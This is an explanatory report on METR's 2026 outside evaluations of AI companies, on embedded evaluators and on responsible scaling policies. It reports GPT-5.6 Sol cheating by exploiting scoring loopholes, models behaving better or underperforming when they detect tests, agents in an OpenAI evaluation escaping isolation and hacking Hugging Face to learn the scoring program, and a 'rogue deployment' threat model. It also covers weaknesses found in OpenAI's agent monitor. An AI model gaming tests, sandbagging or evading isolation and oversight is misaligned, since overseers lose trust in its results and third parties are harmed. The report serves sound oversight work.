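In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup, a problem that more tasks would not have solved. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, for instance to get a pass from the scoring program without doing the work.

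METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, close to Opus 4.6's. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, almost seven working weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR couldn't simply discard them because many came from the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Excluding the attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

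The 11-hour figure is more like a lower bound than a best guess, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loopholes. The 270-hour figure includes credit for work it didn't do. Neither is a good measure of how much real work Sol could finish, though the high rate of cheating is worrying in itself.

A model could also distort results by doing worse than it can. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that AI systems can typically detect when they are being tested, and that they can and do behave better during tests. Capable systems may also hold back on tests of ability. METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance, and is exploring more realistic simulations and ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested. It is unsure whether simulations can become realistic enough.

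### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

METR's next large update came on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focus on skills that matter for automated AI research, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

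Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised.

One likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model when its code runs or its mathematical answer is right, but can't automatically check whether a research direction is promising. Nearly all of METR's older tasks have answers that a program can score, so they favour the abilities that are easiest to train. The failure at designing evaluations is also good evidence that these models could not yet take over METR's own work.

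### Does AI make people faster?

A model that can do an eight-hour task alone might still save an expert little time. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

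This result is now mainly of historical interest. METR's follow-up suggests that newer models do speed developers up, but the trial's design no longer measures the effect reliably. According to the METR progress report, some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to work without AI on tasks it would speed up. The measured benefit was therefore probably too low. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so it is hard to measure how long each task took.

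METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The gap is plausible, since AI help encourages people to do things that weren't worth the effort before, such as building a polished dashboard for a small project. METR doubts even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

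Another METR study compared the cost of AI and human work using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The AI models, working alone with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR put the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000, so the contribution from AI was tiny. METR didn't test the newest models, or people working together with AI, which is how most AI research now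 happens.

By November 2026, METR had much better access to that kind of work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an investigation inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to its use as an assistant to human researchers.

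### Naam's case against the chart

Naam argues that data from inside AI companies contradict what people infer from METR's chart. He calculates that AI agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He says the benchmark trend predicts horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and that the gap is growing.

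OpenAI's data are informative because they come from work the company needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended on the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

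METR's caveats support much of Naam's argument. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Agents also score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which first announced the method, said that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

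The multiples of 33 and 41 are less convincing. They imply 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, which Naam took from a rule of thumb that links scores on a general capability index to METR's horizons. METR measured a horizon of three or four hours for Mythos Preview, though that is a different company's model. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 11 to 15 times shorter. Some of the remaining gap is a difference in units. METR's times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such an expert and the full factor of ten applies, 16 minutes becomes 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, which is close to the horizon measured for Mythos Preview.

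The claim that real-world progress is slow depends heavily on the success rate used. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two bands, each placed at its geometric midpoint, gives an 80% horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the pattern fits agents that can finish many more long tasks than they could in March but are not much more dependable on short ones.

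## Outside investigators inside AI companies

The dispute over METR's chart depends partly on figures that OpenAI chose to publish about its own research. METR has increasingly tried to collect such evidence itself. In 2026 its staff tested internal models from four companies, helped investigate a hacking incident at OpenAI, and spent eleven weeks measuring the pace of research at Anthropic. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, records and staff.

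### From testing models to examining companies

METR's early evaluations mostly tested one model around the time of its release. But AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, and an AI agent that writes code or runs experiments for its developer could do damage inside the company during that time. How much damage depends on what the agent has permission to do and how closely people monitor it, neither of which METR can find out by giving the model tasks.

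Test results can depend on facts that only the company knows. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

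METR (2025) announced in November that it would assess the risk of loss of control for each company "as an entity" and combine the results into public, industry-wide assessments. It would still test the most advanced models, but also look at real-world effects, extrapolate from trends and ask the companies for information. That same month, OpenAI still described third-party assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as evaluations of frontier models, which confirm or add to the evidence for a company's safety claims.

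METR had already tried part of the new approach when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR (2025) read both redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. As a result, Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times.

METR still tests individual models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, among others. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use.

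### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first industry-wide assessment, which METR published on 19 May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally.

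METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. "Means" covered the harmful actions that agents could take inside a company, and "motive" covered why they might try. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly" had both the means and a reason to set up a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without anyone's knowledge. This is a limited claim about what agents could have done, but METR could not have made it from a pre-release test, because whether people would notice a rogue deployment depends on the company as much as on the model.

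METR also wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR released, according to the METR thread in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, nothing else important to its conclusions had been removed, which gave readers a fair idea of how much they were missing.

### A disagreement with Anthropic

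Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and METR reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on automated AI research. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its 8 May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

One of the main problems was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

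Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The review is some evidence of METR's independence, because METR publicly disagreed with a company it depends on for access.

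### Two investigations at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

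In its report of 26 August, METR described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, which resembles the cheating it had seen in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said he lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing when working together. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanation of the agents' motives, which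 depends more on interpretation. OpenAI had the right to redact the published report.

A second exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August and tested the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

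The investigators found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The findings apply to the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the pilot. OpenAI says the investigation helped it strengthen the safeguards during the expansion.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary, and they could not disclose whether it had. AI companies have good reasons to keep the details of security weaknesses private, and they also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, but neither concern explains why the evaluators couldn't say whether OpenAI had removed anything. METR and Redwood said they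 expected more transparency in future.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR conducted its most thorough investigation at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. The investigation took roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with about six for the monitoring pilot. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

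METR wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up the development of AI. If so, dangerous abilities might appear with little warning. METR had reasons to doubt this. Research tends to give diminishing returns, and AI progress depends on growing amounts of computing power, so a large acceleration would probably need a very large increase in some other input.

Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training, the computing power it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and its forecasts for future ones. By the end, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure what it implied for broader, vaguer ones. METR's larger task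 set, published two weeks later, supports that caution, because models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment.

#### The benchmark estimate

The figure of 1.9 for the acceleration since October 2025 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, then divided the new rate by the old one. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it would previously have made in two.

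The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, which is wider than its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Bot Mutiny adds that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would probably exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

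Anthropic had completed three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Adding the recent internal models weakens that argument and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the safety report for a Claude Haiku model. This is the best evidence so far that evaluators need to see what companies have not released.

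#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra progress, a company moving at twice its old rate would have moved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

METR based the 80% on several kinds of evidence. It was confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster, which ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys of staff suggested that using AI about doubled the pace of progress. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share had grown since.

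Staff estimate much higher gains in their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. That was double the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. It's hard to see how a twelvefold gain could only double the pace of progress, unless the self-reports are much too high or AI mostly speeds up work that wasn't holding the research back.

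METR acknowledged that these answers were hard to interpret. It had good reason to, since it had criticised Anthropic's survey in May and developers in its own 2025 trial had badly misjudged their speed. The evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is therefore weaker than the evidence that the acceleration happened.

Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, the kind of acceleration METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in February. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

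The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates real-world effects, as it sometimes has. It may be too high because AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These expectations make it less likely that METR's finding resulted from confirmation bias.

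### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information, which it couldn't do after the monitoring pilot.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, which a reader would most want to check before believing that the acceleration could continue. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

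The public therefore couldn't judge the evidence from the report, and METR said people had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. This reliance matters more than it would for a simple measurement because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the METR staff who saw it disagreed among themselves. Another team with the same access might have reached a noticeably different number.

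Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who leads much of its safety work, gave a longer explanation, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had decided correctly, though it was still weighing the decision.

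The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, because competitors could have copied the methods that made Anthropic faster if METR had described them. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence would have been dangerous to publish and how much was only valuable to Anthropic.

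#### What Anthropic had told the public

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain picture in the private version, which METR also read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

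METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a summary of its best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Nobody outside the company would have known this without METR's access.

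In September, Anthropic still didn't report a sustained doubling. Zvi says its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. That is consistent with METR's figure, since "at least 1.5" could mean two, and METR had five more weeks of data. Still, the two estimates show that a company and an outside team can give readers quite different impressions from overlapping evidence.

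The exact number matters because Anthropic's published responsible scaling policy commits the company to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. One threshold concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main report, is more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

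### The September pledges

On 12 September, while METR's staff were still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic pledged to host independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. According to McCandlish, Anthropic and METR had started work on METR's study of acceleration well before the pledge, and he cited the study as an example of why such evaluators are useful.

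In October, METR proposed an alignment assessment in which evaluators would try to understand the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do. For their own experiments, evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones reports that this access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

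These requests are demanding, but an evaluator who has only the finished model can observe bad behaviour without knowing what caused it. With the training code, the evaluator could change one part of the training, run it again on a smaller scale and see whether the behaviour disappears. The evaluator would also rely less on the company's account of how it trained the model.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

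On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do, and the groups' announcements include some of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms made public |
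|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements"; a smaller scope than METR proposed in October |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people at OpenAI for four months; two public reports; OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to |
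| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access"; mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

OpenAI said that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, model versions saved during training, and conversations with staff. This is far more access than METR had when it tested GPT-4, but less than Altman promised. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

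Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If all six people work full-time, they will do about 24 person-months of work, roughly four times as much as METR did at Anthropic.

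OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. It may also redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not do so solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the monitoring pilot, after which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions.

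Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule could stop Apollo from publishing an employee's mistaken rumour, but also a true account that OpenAI would rather not confirm.

#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

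Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. OpenAI can approve each member of the research teams in many cases, choose which employees they speak to, and set different terms for each group. It also calls the assessments "collaborations". Its power to choose the employees matters especially for Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A few well-placed employees might know of a counterexample, and Apollo might never learn that it had missed them.

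*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, is more positive. He considers the four groups credible and is glad that OpenAI is doing this at all. But he says the agreements plainly fall short of employee-level access, and that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Their objection deserves some weight because they know from experience how much OpenAI researchers can normally see. Zvi also notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from that stronger pledge, though he hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping it.

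OpenAI defends these agreements as only the first phase and says longer embedded engagements will follow. It says the access will let assessors pursue independent evaluations and "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". The monitoring pilot supports this, since two outsiders who had only three weeks found weaknesses that OpenAI then had to fix. OpenAI also wants several outside groups with different methods, which makes one group's blind spot less likely to affect every assessment.

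A limited trial is a reasonable way to begin, particularly when outsiders will handle some of the company's most valuable secrets. But OpenAI can run a trial without choosing which of its employees the assessors can question, and Altman pledged the same access an employee has.

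## Safety commitments and audit standards

Outside assessors need standards to judge AI companies by. The law provided very few when Barnes's team began testing models, so former OpenAI staff tried to create some. Christiano and Barnes's team designed the responsible scaling policy, a kind of promise that companies could make about dangerous models. Brundage's institute, AVERI, came later and works on how outsiders could check whether companies keep such promises.

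### How a responsible scaling policy works

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI company names a dangerous ability that future models might have and states which safeguards it would need to handle a model with that ability. The company promises to test its models for the ability as they improve and, if a model gains it before the safeguards are ready, to stop scaling until they are. "Scaling" means making models more capable by any method, including better training techniques and more computing power.

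In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), ARC Evals, the team that became METR, proposed that every policy cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The first four correspond to the steps above. Accountability means that outsiders can tell whether the company is following the policy, and that the company can't change it hastily or in secret.

In one of METR's examples, a language model becomes able to guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer couldn't keep users from getting the help, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with that ability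 until its security improved. For some abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, adequate safeguards might need major scientific advances, and METR suggested that a policy could then require an indefinite pause.

METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups could disagree about when models would become dangerous and still agree on what to do once tests showed that they were. This only works if the tests give clear results. METR warned that the science of testing was very new and might not produce tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

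METR saw voluntary promises as practice for regulation and did not expect them to be enough. It edited its post a month after publication because readers worried that it was offering companies a substitute for law. METR also suggested an exception for a company whose rivals kept scaling dangerously. Once the company had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, it might keep scaling too, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

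### The weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) turned this into detailed rules. A model crossed one of the policy's thresholds, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It ran full tests if "effective compute" had increased fourfold or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A fourfold increase in effective compute meant an improvement as large as Anthropic would expect from training the older model with four times the computing power. Testers had to work out how an attacker might use the model, then see how much help they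 could get from it with an attacker's resources. They used versions without the usual safety training, because a model trained to refuse a request may still be capable of fulfilling it.

If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, even without finding that the model was dangerous. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision.

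A model over the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which came in two parts:

- For deployment, Anthropic needed several layers of defence against misuse. It had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the model, and that it could quickly fix any weakness they found.
- For security, it had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. State hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope. Anthropic expected this to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

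If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use faster measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Failing that, it had to replace the model with a weaker one or, if security was the problem, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

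Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Researchers prioritised filters for dangerous requests largely because of the policy. Many departments then had to install the filters, keep their running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked. Karnofsky has an interest in presenting the policy as a success, but he says he is unsure whether this result was worth the effort. His account is good evidence that a voluntary promise can change what a company does.

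### How much of the idea came from METR

Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, but Anthropic (2023) wrote in the policy that it followed the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals". In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating that framework. METR credited Christiano with much of the framework's content and design. Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic, helped METR develop and pitch the basic idea.

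Anthropic's documents show that the general plan came from outside the company. It may not have started with METR either, since Kokotajlo remembers much the same plan from OpenAI in 2022.

Anthropic contributed the safety levels, which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It worked out most of the safeguards, while ARC Evals helped with the tests for autonomous replication, its speciality. Under the first policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and gathering resources without human help. This trigger was the part of the policy closest to METR's own research. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024, after about a year, because it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3 safeguards.

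OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged both companies to adopt broadly similar standards. The timing is consistent with this claim, but Anthropic is describing its own influence, and the British government was also urging companies to adopt such policies in 2023. METR's ideas probably reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly through Anthropic's example, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that METR influenced Anthropic.

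By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared the published policies and found that they had many parts in common, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment or development.

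### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include the promise.

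Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards, but protecting model weights against theft by states became an industry recommendation.

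Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match their safety measures. Neither applies in a close race with even one careless company, where a pledge to pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

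Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, puts more weight on flaws in the old design. One was that the tests were inconclusive. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic could neither rule out a high risk from its models nor give others compelling evidence of one. Karnofsky thinks that pausing on such evidence would mostly look like crying wolf, and that METR overestimated in its 2023 post how much the tests would reveal. METR had warned that the tests might not be good enough, but it had underestimated how long a company could go without a clear answer.

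The next level of safeguards was also out of reach. People generally understood it to require protection against state-backed theft, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that it would have a similar effect. Williams and Freund explain that if crossing a threshold meant enormous costs or a pause, Anthropic had a strong and perverse incentive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed it.

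The change already matters for automated AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development needed, at minimum, security against theft by states. Under version 3.0, Anthropic is instead to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish an externally reviewed report. The threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic used a later baseline, so it doesn't settle whether a model has crossed that threshold. But it makes the old requirement look much more likely to have applied than it did in February.

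#### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, and must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It grades its own progress on them but does not treat them as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch security research projects.

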